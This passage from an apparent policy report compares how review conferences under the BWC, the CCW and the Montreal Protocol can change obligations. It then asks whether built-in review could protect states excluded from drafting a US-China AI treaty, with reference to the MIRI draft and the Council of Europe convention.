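| Clearing up a doubtful entry | Consultation under Article V | A set procedure that could end in a visit |
| Investigating a suspicious outbreak or attack | An inquiry by the UN Secretary-General, if the state concerned invites one | A field investigation |
| Investigating a suspicious laboratory | A complaint to the Security Council | A facility investigation |

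Cuba could have used the measure in the fourth row in 1997, when it asked for an investigation of its insect infestation and received a letter from the chair instead.

Russia tried to narrow the Convention itself. Article I bans agents based on why a state holds them, and Russia wanted to add definitions of more than a dozen terms and quantities below which possession would count as legitimate. Ward believes Russia was trying to protect a continuing weapons programme. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the Convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to give only the Security Council, where it has a veto, the power to order an investigation.

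Many non-aligned states wanted the protocol to turn Article X into specific duties. They proposed legally obliging rich states to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants. In 1999 they proposed that visits to give technical help take priority over random visits to declared sites, so that in a busy year there might be no random visits. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the effort on export controls. Under their plan, a supplier would have to grant a licence if the buyer's government promised peaceful use, a panel of experts could overrule a refusal, and the Australia Group would have to disband.

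Ward regards the Article X proposals as an attempt to turn an arms control treaty into a development pact and, in Iran's case, to obtain equipment for weapons. He may be right about Iran, but his suspicion does not fit most of the countries that supported the proposals. They had given up biological weapons in a treaty that also promised them technology, and the protocol was their first chance to make that promise as precise as the ban.

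### The American rejection and the replies to it

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support Tóth's text "even with changes". His reasons concerned verification, secrets, the US Senate and trade (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*).

He argued first that the protocol copied a model that does not suit biology. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors can regularly visit each plant that makes the key ingredients because these plants are limited in number and recognisable. Almost any biological facility of some size could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would therefore have covered an almost arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. Most visits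 would have gone to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the 1994 mandate was to strengthen the Convention and did not mention uncovering secret programmes. They thought the fair comparison was with the existing Convention, which had no checks. A typical European country would have had to declare only tens of sites, chosen because they mattered most. Mahley's argument is strong against the random visits, which would seldom have caught a careful cheat, but weaker against investigations, because a state that already suspects a particular laboratory can direct inspectors to it.

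Mahley's second reason was that visits might expose secrets, both those of the United States' biological defence programme, the largest of any state in the talks, and those of drug companies. A competitor might learn a firm's market position from the size of its equipment. Tóth had tried to deal with this, and Mahley acknowledged that the text included several safeguards that Washington had demanded. The declarations did not require confidential business information. He still found the protection insufficient, and said that the text lacked elements the Senate would need before it could approve a treaty.

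The last reason was export controls. Mahley called the Convention "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty", and the United States would never accept limits on its controls. But this was partly an objection to demands that other delegations were still making. Ward, who shared Mahley's view of those demands, writes that Tóth's text had largely left them out.

The rejection also reversed the earlier American position. In 1994 Mahley had told the special conference that all the measures in the protocol should be mandatory and legally binding. In 1998 the United States joined 28 other governments in a paper calling for the protocol's early adoption. Six days before his speech, the G8 foreign ministers, including the American one, had welcomed the work on compliance measures. Mahley maintained that the American concerns were long-standing. Ward describes an American government split between two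 approaches until 2000, and the change of president in January 2001 probably settled the matter in favour of the sceptics.

Two weeks before the United States rejected the protocol, the former ambassador James Leonard told a congressional hearing that completing it would improve American security despite its clear imperfections, according to a State Department account published with the testimony in Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

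### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Ward argues that the protocol had already failed. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old bracketed draft. Three days later nine states, among them India, Indonesia and Mexico, repeated their demand for binding rules on exports. Russia wanted its definitions included, and Russia and China demanded the removal of investigations into suspicious outbreaks, the measure that would have applied to Sverdlovsk. Any of these governments could have blocked consensus.

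Pearson and colleagues, by contrast, report that in the opening days of the July session, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the about 55 active states supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision before that year's review conference.

Both accounts may be accurate. Governments often accept a text as a basis while hoping to change it, and some that complained in May may have been bargaining. Ward notes that non-aligned critics and China had also won late concessions in the chemical weapons and test ban talks, which both ended in treaties. He thinks the dissatisfaction was much greater this time, but he had left the delegation in February and was defending his government's record. Since the United States had ruled out any amended version, the other critics never had to choose between Tóth's text and no protocol.

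The remaining states could have finished the protocol on their own, as Pearson and colleagues urged, but they did not try. A protocol without the United States would have left out the largest biological defence programme and much of the world's biotechnology industry, and inspections, unlike a simple ban, are of little use in places that have not accepted them. The group last met in August 2001, though nobody has cancelled its mandate.

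### Yearly meetings and an office of three

The review conference at the end of 2001 broke down when the United States proposed ending the mandate. The parties resumed a year later and agreed only to meet every year to discuss set subjects, such as national laws and the security of dangerous microbes. At these meetings they could exchange ideas but not adopt new commitments.

The parties created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006, and it began with three full-time staff. It organises meetings, collects the yearly reports and helps states that ask for advice. The 2022 conference added a fourth post, but only until 2027. After twenty years of review, the parties had this office instead of the organisation that the protocol would have set up.

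### The working group of 2022

The ninth review conference, in late 2022, put verification back on the agenda. According to the Arms Control Association (2024), one reason was that Russia's accusations against the United States and Ukraine that year had again shown that the parties had no accepted way to examine such a charge. The conference's Italian president, Leonardo Bencini, later said its main aim had been to "break a 21-year-old deadlock".

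The conference did this by setting up the working group that is also trying to reform the yearly reports, and gave it 60 working days between 2023 and 2026. The group's seven topics are cooperation under Article X, science and technology, the yearly reports, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a country attacked with biological weapons, and the Convention's organisation and finances. The conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, one for science advice and one for cooperation.

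The two mechanisms are part of the same bargain. Western states have pushed hardest for science advice and more oversight, while many developing states want help and access to technology. In August 2026, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match.

The proposed science and cooperation mechanisms would be funded differently. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports agreement that the compulsory dues of all parties would pay for the experts on the science mechanism's main committee. The cooperation mechanism would give Article X an institution, but its trust fund would rely on voluntary gifts, so no party would have to pay for the cooperation it is supposed to deliver. India has pointed out that the fund was originally to draw on compulsory dues too, and that its supporters gave this up for the sake of consensus. Donors may also gain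 influence, since one proposal would let a party that gave more than 10 per cent of the yearly target observe the fund's steering group.

In October 2025, the chair of the BWC Working Group circulated a draft report that recommended another working group on verification. The new group would study declarations, on-site checks, investigations and a possible new organisation. Negotiators had already covered much the same list in a full treaty text by 2001. The group would report to the review conference after next, in 2032, more than forty years after the parties asked their experts for the first study. The draft also proposes raising the support unit to seven staff. It would leave the 1994 mandate in place, so a government could still argue for reopening the old negotiation.

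### August 2026

The 2022 conference had urged the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group did not. In February 2026, CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) estimated that 75 per cent of the draft had been agreed at least informally, while the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, warned that the rest might be the hardest part.

The ninth session opened on 17 August 2026, and that day several delegations objected to wording they had already accepted in private. The next day Meyer announced that delegations had formally agreed 90.6 per cent of the text. This figure makes the report look closer to adoption than it was, because each agreed paragraph is provisional and a government that dislikes the final package can withdraw its consent to all of them.

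Most delegations broadly support the draft, according to CBW Events. A week before the August session, ministers from the two recent objectors, Iran and Russia, agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. Russia has resisted letting the yearly meetings make decisions instead of the review conferences. If it prevails, the Convention could act only once every five years.

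The United States was often an obstacle too. It was the only state to speak against letting the cooperation fund accept money from donors outside the Convention, such as the European Union. It also raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the section on verification, although it had itself proposed a binding regime in 1994. In February, delegations had still disagreed over whether every verification measure must be binding or some could be voluntary. The remaining obstacles in August therefore came largely from two of the drafting powers and Iran.

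The dispute over Article X was the hardest to resolve. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the American non-profit NTI, singles out transfer controls as remaining deeply contested. On the last day, 21 August, delegates agreed to recall what earlier review conferences had said about trade restrictions. They then spent much of an hour on a sentence calling on states to keep their transfer rules consistent with the Convention, "including inter alia Article X".

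According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the United States, France, Germany and Japan wanted the sentence to refer only to "the Convention", arguing that naming one article would play down the others. Iran, Cuba, Belarus and China wanted it to name Article X because the section was about cooperation. Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo preferred the shorter wording, so developing countries were not all on one side. The United States offered to accept the reference to Article X in exchange for a new paragraph on aid that mentioned Article III. Cuba and China refused, Iran proposed a sentence opposing the use of Article III to restrict peaceful trade, and the original sentence remained unresolved.

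The wording agreed at review conferences matters because the parties have no court or inspectorate to apply the Convention. An importer that has lost a contract can do little more than quote that wording, and an exporter does not want text it agreed to quoted against it.

Delegates made more progress on other subjects. A small group led by the Netherlands found a compromise on what the new verification group should discuss, using the language of Article I. Delegates also agreed on yearly reports from the science mechanism. By the end of the session, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. Much of this happened in private meetings held at the same time, which some small delegations could not follow because they had only one person present.

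### What is left for December and 2027

The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. In a video message on the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Convention lacks a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation, and a way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If the parties adopt it, the draft report would create the first two and postpone verification.

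The parties' yearly meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would have to approve the group's recommendations. Meyer has suggested arranging for that conference to put some of them into effect immediately rather than leaving them until 2032.

In August Bencini warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". CBW Events doubts that many governments would pay for four more years of talks after a failure, and reports that some delegates are already wondering about a different forum. The obvious one is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which could be used for investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice they need. It contains nothing like the Convention's Article X, so states that mainly want investigations would no longer have to offer cooperation in return, and developing states would lose their best bargaining position in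 this field.

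## Review processes that can change binding obligations

Review conferences have never amended the NPT or the BWC, but the parties to two other agreements have repeatedly made binding law at later meetings. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or cannot spare civilians, such as some mines. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

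### A convention built to take additions

The CCW consists of a short framework and a set of protocols, each on one kind of weapon. It had broader authorship than the NPT because a UN conference adopted it. It has 128 parties, according to its entry in the UN's treaty register, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*.

Under the original text of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state joins by accepting the framework and at least two protocols, and it can accept more at any time. Any party may propose an amendment or a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties, and at least 18, agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference to consider it. All states, including those that have not joined the Convention, may take full part in negotiating a new protocol.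 If no conference had met within ten years of entry into force, any party could ask for a review.

The ten years ran out in December 1993, and the first review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. It produced Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The delegates could not agree on mines and had to meet again in Geneva, where they adopted a stricter version of the mines protocol in May 1996. The new version covers civil wars and requires that metal detectors can find anti-personnel mines. It also requires mines laid outside marked and guarded areas to destroy or deactivate themselves.

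On the last day of the second review conference, held from 11 to 21 December 2001, the parties amended Article 1 of the Convention to include civil wars. The original Convention had applied only to wars between states and some wars of national liberation, although most wars by then were internal.

None of these changes bound a state that did not accept it. An amendment enters into force in the same way as the original treaty, through the consent of individual governments, and a new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) drew up a form that lets governments accept the 2001 amendment and each protocol separately. Opposing states in a war may therefore have accepted different rules. Under the Convention, the parties to a protocol remain bound by it towards each other, even if another state in the same war has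 not accepted it.

States without large arsenals obtained binding rules from these conferences, but mostly where the military powers had little to give up. Sweden had campaigned for the laser ban since the 1980s, and the United States dropped its opposition only weeks before the conference. Armies had hardly begun to field such weapons. Mines were in almost every arsenal, and the 1996 rules fell far short of the complete ban that many governments wanted. Those governments negotiated a separate ban outside the CCW and signed it in Ottawa in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

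### Autonomous weapons

The parties have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision since 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings of experts before the fifth review conference created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. It works by consensus and has had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), its latest mandate, from 2023, was to develop elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

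Frequent meetings did not bring agreement closer. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a 31-minute annual meeting in 2025. Delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to a final report that set the dates for 2026. The expert group adopted its own report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work.

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia disputed the rights of observers and held up the proceedings, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. By halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

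*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the final days of drafting. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but the successive drafts clearly show how the majority's position weakened.

| When | What the parties would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
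| Thursday evening | The same, with the main words in brackets and "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions" |
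| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, by consensus |

The parties adopted the last version. Russia had reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and the head of its delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week. Both governments maintain that existing law is enough.

The parties now have until 2028 to work out a text whose legal status is undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see it less favorably (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

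Russia had reason to block a protocol even though it could have declined to join one and so avoided new obligations. A protocol can set a standard that other governments, courts and the press use to judge armies that have not accepted it. The majority, for its part, made one concession after another because it wanted Russia and the United States inside the process, and a treaty without the main producers would do little to limit the weapons.

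Under the Convention, 65 of the 128 parties could make the Secretary-General call a conference on a new protocol. If most of the 98 supporters are parties, there are enough of them to do so, but they have not used this power. The conference would probably still work by consensus, though, so the same two governments could attend and block a protocol. Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as opponents of mines did in 1997 and opponents of nuclear weapons did in 2017.

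### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own limits

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Its drafters expected the science to change, so they let the parties alter the numbers without a new treaty. They called such a change an adjustment, and it works in four steps:

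1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available substitutes and the costs at least every four years.
2. A party proposes a new limit, and the secretariat sends the proposal to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the change. That majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting.
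4. The UN Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the new limit normally takes effect six months later.

The treaty text, as quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes these decisions "binding on all Parties". No parliament has to ratify them. A government that objects can only leave the Protocol, which it may do with a year's notice after four years under its limits.

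Adjustments can change the limits on chemicals that the Protocol already covers, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. They took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment, which added ten more CFCs and two solvents, needed twenty ratifications and took effect only in August 1992.

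Later meetings continued to tighten the controls. In 1992 the parties brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1996 for industrial countries. In 1995, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, they lowered one part of the cap on a group of substitutes from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent by replacing a few words in the treaty.

Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. Industrial countries used most of them, so a few large consumers could block any change. The UN Environment Programme's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities.

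Suppose that 100 developing countries and 50 industrial countries vote. A proposal needs 100 votes in all, which the developing countries could supply by themselves. But it also needs at least 51 votes from the developing countries and 26 from the industrial countries, so either group can block it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have so far agreed on adjustments by consensus, so they have not needed to vote. The NPT's voting rule is also unused, but a state outvoted there could ignore the result. An outvoted party to the Montreal Protocol would have to comply, so it gains little by holding out alone. This probably makes consensus easier to reach, although nobody can directly observe the effect of an unused rule.

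### India, China and the fund

Most developing countries used only small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987 and had a small part in writing the Montreal Protocol. Its drafters gave them ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. The drafters made only vague promises to help with the cost of substitutes, and India and China refused to join.

The two countries had about two billion people in 1990. At the developing-country limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have used some 600,000 tonnes a year, when the whole world had used roughly a million tonnes in 1986. If they stayed outside, they would have no limit at all. Both governments knew that the industrial countries could not protect the ozone layer without them. They wanted access to the new technology and a fund to pay for the switch.

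The United States resisted promising new money until shortly before the London meeting, then agreed. The parties set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years, plus another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Trade restrictions gave them a reason of their own to accept. The Protocol banned its parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and from exporting the chemicals to them starting in 1993, and it provided for later bans on products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and perhaps, later, export markets. The bans also give parties a reason to accept amendments, because a state that does not accept the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

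Under Article 5 of the London text, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the funding and the transfer of technology. If a developing country has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it can notify the secretariat. The other parties must consider its case at their next meeting, and until then they cannot start proceedings against it for breaking the limits. Developing countries therefore kept part of their leverage after they joined, unlike the non-nuclear states after the NPT's extension in 1995.

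Industrial countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of contributions, and the money must come on top of their other aid. They were wary of setting a precedent, probably with climate change in mind, and the last paragraph of the article on the fund provides that the fund does not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

Developing countries and other countries have equal control of the money. UNEP's *Executive Committee* describes a board with seven members from each group, with the chair alternating between the groups. If the board votes, a decision needs two-thirds of the members (ten of the fourteen) and a majority of each group. Four members of either group can therefore block a decision that the other ten support.

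The rest of the arrangement also favours small governments. The fund pays the travel costs of board members from developing countries, while the NPT's shared budget does not cover delegates' travel. According to the Multilateral Fund, donors refill it every three years. It has paid to close CFC factories, convert others to new chemicals, set up national ozone offices, and train technicians and customs officers. EIA (2025), a British environmental campaign group, contrasts it with the Global Environment Facility, which serves six conventions and takes only broad guidance from their parties.

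Developing countries had to end nearly all use of CFCs by 2010, and most did. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

### Five design variables

The four treaties differ in five features of their design. The table also shows what their later meetings produce.

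| | NPT | BWC | CCW | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule in practice | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus, with a binding vote if it fails |
| What later meetings produce | Political commitments, and the 1995 extension | Political commitments | Law for the states that accept it | New limits for every party; new chemicals for those that ratify |
| What other states can withhold | Their votes in 1995; little since | Little | Little | Membership, and compliance if the money does not come |
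| Money for poorer members | None tied to the reviews | Small and voluntary | None tied to new rules | A fund that industrial countries must finance |
| Frequency of meetings | Four years in five | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Expert advice | None | No standing body yet | Government delegates | Panels of specialists who write their own reports |

How often the parties meet seems to matter least. The CCW's parties met almost as often as those of the Montreal Protocol and spent twelve years on autonomous weapons without opening a negotiation. The BWC's parties have also met nearly every year since 2003. But when a majority has the power to act, annual meetings let it act quickly. The Montreal parties tightened the limits on CFCs in June 1990 and again in November 1992, which a five-year cycle would not have allowed.

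Expert panels helped under the Montreal Protocol because they answered questions that governments could act on, such as whether a substitute existed for a given use and what it cost. The panels did not need every government's approval for their findings, but the CCW's expert group did, so the dispute that divided the governments also shaped its report. Still, information alone would not have settled the CCW dispute, since Russia and the United States did not lack facts about autonomous weapons.

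Money was essential only for making an expensive obligation acceptable to governments that had not caused the problem. It would have done little for the CCW, where the states that objected were rich enough to comply and wanted to keep the weapons.

The decision rule and the bargaining position of the non-drafting states mattered most, and their bargaining position probably explains the decision rule. Industrial countries gave up the consumption test, which had let a few of them block any adjustment, at the meeting where they were trying to bring in India and China. Under the CCW, the states that wanted a treaty needed Russia and the United States more than those two needed anything from them. Consensus suited Russia and the United States, so they had no reason to change the rule. The states negotiating the failed BWC protocol faced a similar problem, because the government with the largest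 biotechnology industry could do without the protocol.

The comparison may also make the Montreal design look better than it is. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes appeared quickly, and some of the largest producers stood to profit from selling those substitutes. Governments may have accepted a binding vote because they expected to agree anyway. They also limited such votes to changing quantities and dates for chemicals already on a list. When the parties decided in 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, they had to use an amendment, which binds only the states that have ratified it.

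## Could built-in review make up for an AI treaty drafted by a few powers?

The United States and China have the leading AI companies and most of the world's AI computing power, so they are the most likely to draft a treaty limiting dangerous AI development. They do not seem close to agreeing on one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a July 2026 Brookings briefing, describes them as moving apart. If they did agree on a text and opened it to every state, the other governments would be roughly where Mexico and Sweden were in 1967, able to criticise the wording but not control it. Whether a review clause would help them depends mostly on its details, and several such clauses have already been written.

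### What existing texts provide

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Japan, Canada and Uruguay. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among the signatories that have not ratified.

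The convention's review arrangements are loose. It requires the parties to "consult periodically" in a Conference of the Parties but sets no interval (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council's Secretary General convenes the conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties ask. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention and can consider amendments. Its voting rule is still open, because the parties have a year after entry into force to agree on rules of procedure by consensus.

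Any party can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member governments, must then approve it, and it takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The United States and Japan have no vote on that committee. If they ratify, they could block an amendment by refusing to accept it, but could not make the committee approve one.

A state that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations can join the convention only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties. The states with the best reason to object to who drafted the treaty therefore cannot simply join and raise their objections as parties. The conference's scope is also limited, because Article 3 of the convention leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security work, and excludes most research on systems not yet released.

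The United Nations, by contrast, includes every state but has no AI treaty to review. The General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew about 1,500 participants, according to 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general calls for cooperation but no binding decision.

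The Dialogue did receive a report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which 40 experts had written in three months. A treaty's parties could use such a panel as the ozone treaty's parties use theirs, to get evidence that governments have not negotiated over. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Chinese-language Xinhua article by 王 and 陈 (2026). Song heads a Shanghai research institute and praised China's help in the same speech, but the gap he described is real, and it would leave many delegations at a review unable to check what the leading states told them. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

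The fullest draft of a two-power treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved). That is slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

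An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be the United States and China, its proactive decisions would "require consensus among members", and each member could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. Article XIV, on revision, has four provisions that matter to everyone else:

- Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council considers but "is not obligated to adopt".
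- Amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council".
- The Council convenes a review conference after three years and every three years after that.
- All parties "shall be invited to participate" in the conference, but the article gives it no power to decide anything.

This is weaker than the NPT's arrangement. An NPT amendment needs the consent of the nuclear powers, but it binds only the states that ratify it. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could change the obligations of every other party without their ratification. Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the Board of Governors that oversees NPT inspections, but that board has 35 members, most of them without nuclear weapons, and usually decides by majority.

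MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the amendment process, along with procedures for disputes and withdrawal, as an alternative to military conflict. The amendment process would give the two Council members that alternative, but any other state could only submit a recommendation.

Most proposals for limiting AI hardly discuss how the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses this for an agreement among the NATO states and China to cap training runs. It recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely loosening the cap. The parties would have to agree to those conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

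| | Council of Europe convention | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Members, states that helped negotiate, others by unanimous consent | Any state | NATO states and China first, then others |
| Review | Periodic consultation, no fixed interval | Every three years | Parties consider new conditions after five years |
| Who changes the rules | Committee of Ministers, then every party | The United States and China | The parties, or a chosen group of them |
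| Duration | No end date | "Unlimited" | Five years, plus an optional two |
| Leaving | Three months' notice, no reason needed | Twelve months' notice, extraordinary events, and surrender of large chip clusters | Four months' notice, extraordinary events |

The most useful feature for states outside the drafting group is a date on which the agreement needs their consent again, and Finke's plan has one. But he also suggests that if full agreement looks too unlikely, the text could name a subset of signatories whose consent would be enough. That subset would probably be the leading AI powers, and the other states would lose most of the advantage.

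### Deciding now and reviewing later

The strongest reason to let a few powers draft an AI treaty is speed. Two governments settled the core of the NPT in a few months of private talks, while the open negotiation on inspections for the BWC took more than six years and failed. Scher and colleagues argue that delay could make a treaty unworkable, because violations would be much harder to detect if AI chips spread and training came to need fewer of them. Even a state with no AI industry would be safer if the leading powers stopped a dangerous race quickly, and a review would let it ask for changes later.

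The need for haste justifies a small group writing the first text, but not keeping control of it afterwards. If haste were the only reason for excluding others, the drafters could make the text expire after a few years and negotiate its successor with everyone. The MIRI draft instead has unlimited duration. Its defenders could rightly answer that a lapse would be dangerous if the technology were still dangerous, though the nuclear powers thought the same about the NPT.

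Review can also keep the rules up to date. Drafters in 2027 could not foresee what limit would be sensible in 2032. A limit measured in FLOP becomes looser every year as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, and it may not apply at all if someone discovers a quite different way of building AI.

But a diplomatic conference is too slow a way to change numerical limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last thirty days unless the Council approved it for longer. States that did not draft the treaty need a say in matters that an expert body should not settle alone, such as when to loosen the limits, who gets access to the safe uses of AI, and who pays. Review is useful to them only if it can decide those questions.

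### The case against relying on review

Drafters can give themselves a veto that a review conference cannot remove without their consent. This objection clearly holds for the NPT, but drafters can also choose to give up a veto. The large consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals gave up theirs under the ozone treaty when they needed India and China to join. The AI powers might do the same if they needed something comparable from other states.

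Scher and colleagues also defend the Council's consensus rule on its merits. They expect pressure to relax the limits, and requiring both powers to agree makes that harder. But the rule would only help while the two disagreed. If American and Chinese companies both stood to profit from larger models, the two governments might loosen the limits together. Nobody else could stop them, and smaller states would face the risks without having had a vote.

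A further objection is that drafting powers make promises at reviews and then break them, as the nuclear powers did with most of their disarmament commitments. An AI treaty would probably contain similar promises. The MIRI draft's preamble contains the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, which commits nobody to provide anything in particular. Better wording would help a little, but it would help more to make other states' obligations depend on whether the drafting powers keep their promises. The ozone treaty did this by linking developing countries' compliance to the money and technology they received. This works for promises of money or equipment, but it is harder to apply to a promise to share safety research, since nobody could easily measure whether a government had shared enough.

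The third worry is that early rules favour whoever is ahead when they take effect. MIRI's researchers estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit by mid-2025. The owners could keep using these models, with restrictions on further training, while a country that had none could not train one. An American official warned in 1967 that non-nuclear countries feared being frozen into second-class status, and the government of Indonesia or Kenya could reasonably fear the same under an AI treaty.

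The limits in MIRI's draft would bind the United States and China too, so in that respect the draft resembles the BWC more than the NPT. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among their proposal's drawbacks. A state with no realistic prospect of building a frontier model would give up little by promising not to build one, and many older models are free for anyone to download.

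The inequality lies in how the ban would operate. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and only the Council could approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. An Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the signatures of two foreign inspectors. States may be more willing to accept a rule that applies equally to everyone than to let two competitors administer it. Review could address this by adding members to the Council, which the MIRI draft allows if the existing members agree.

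### What the other states could withhold

Non-drafting states have gained the most when the drafters needed something from them, such as a majority of votes in 1995. The bargaining power of an AI treaty's other parties would depend on what the United States and China needed from them and could not easily get elsewhere.

| What a state could withhold | Who has it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Germany | Dependence on American technology and protection |
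| Sites for data centres | The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, the Nordic countries | Both powers can build at home |
| Energy | Gulf states, Norway, Canada | Both powers generate most of their own electricity |
| Markets | The European Union, India, Japan, Brazil | A ban also hurts local users |
| Accession | Every state, but especially those that could build advanced AI themselves | Sanctions, loss of chips, and possibly force |

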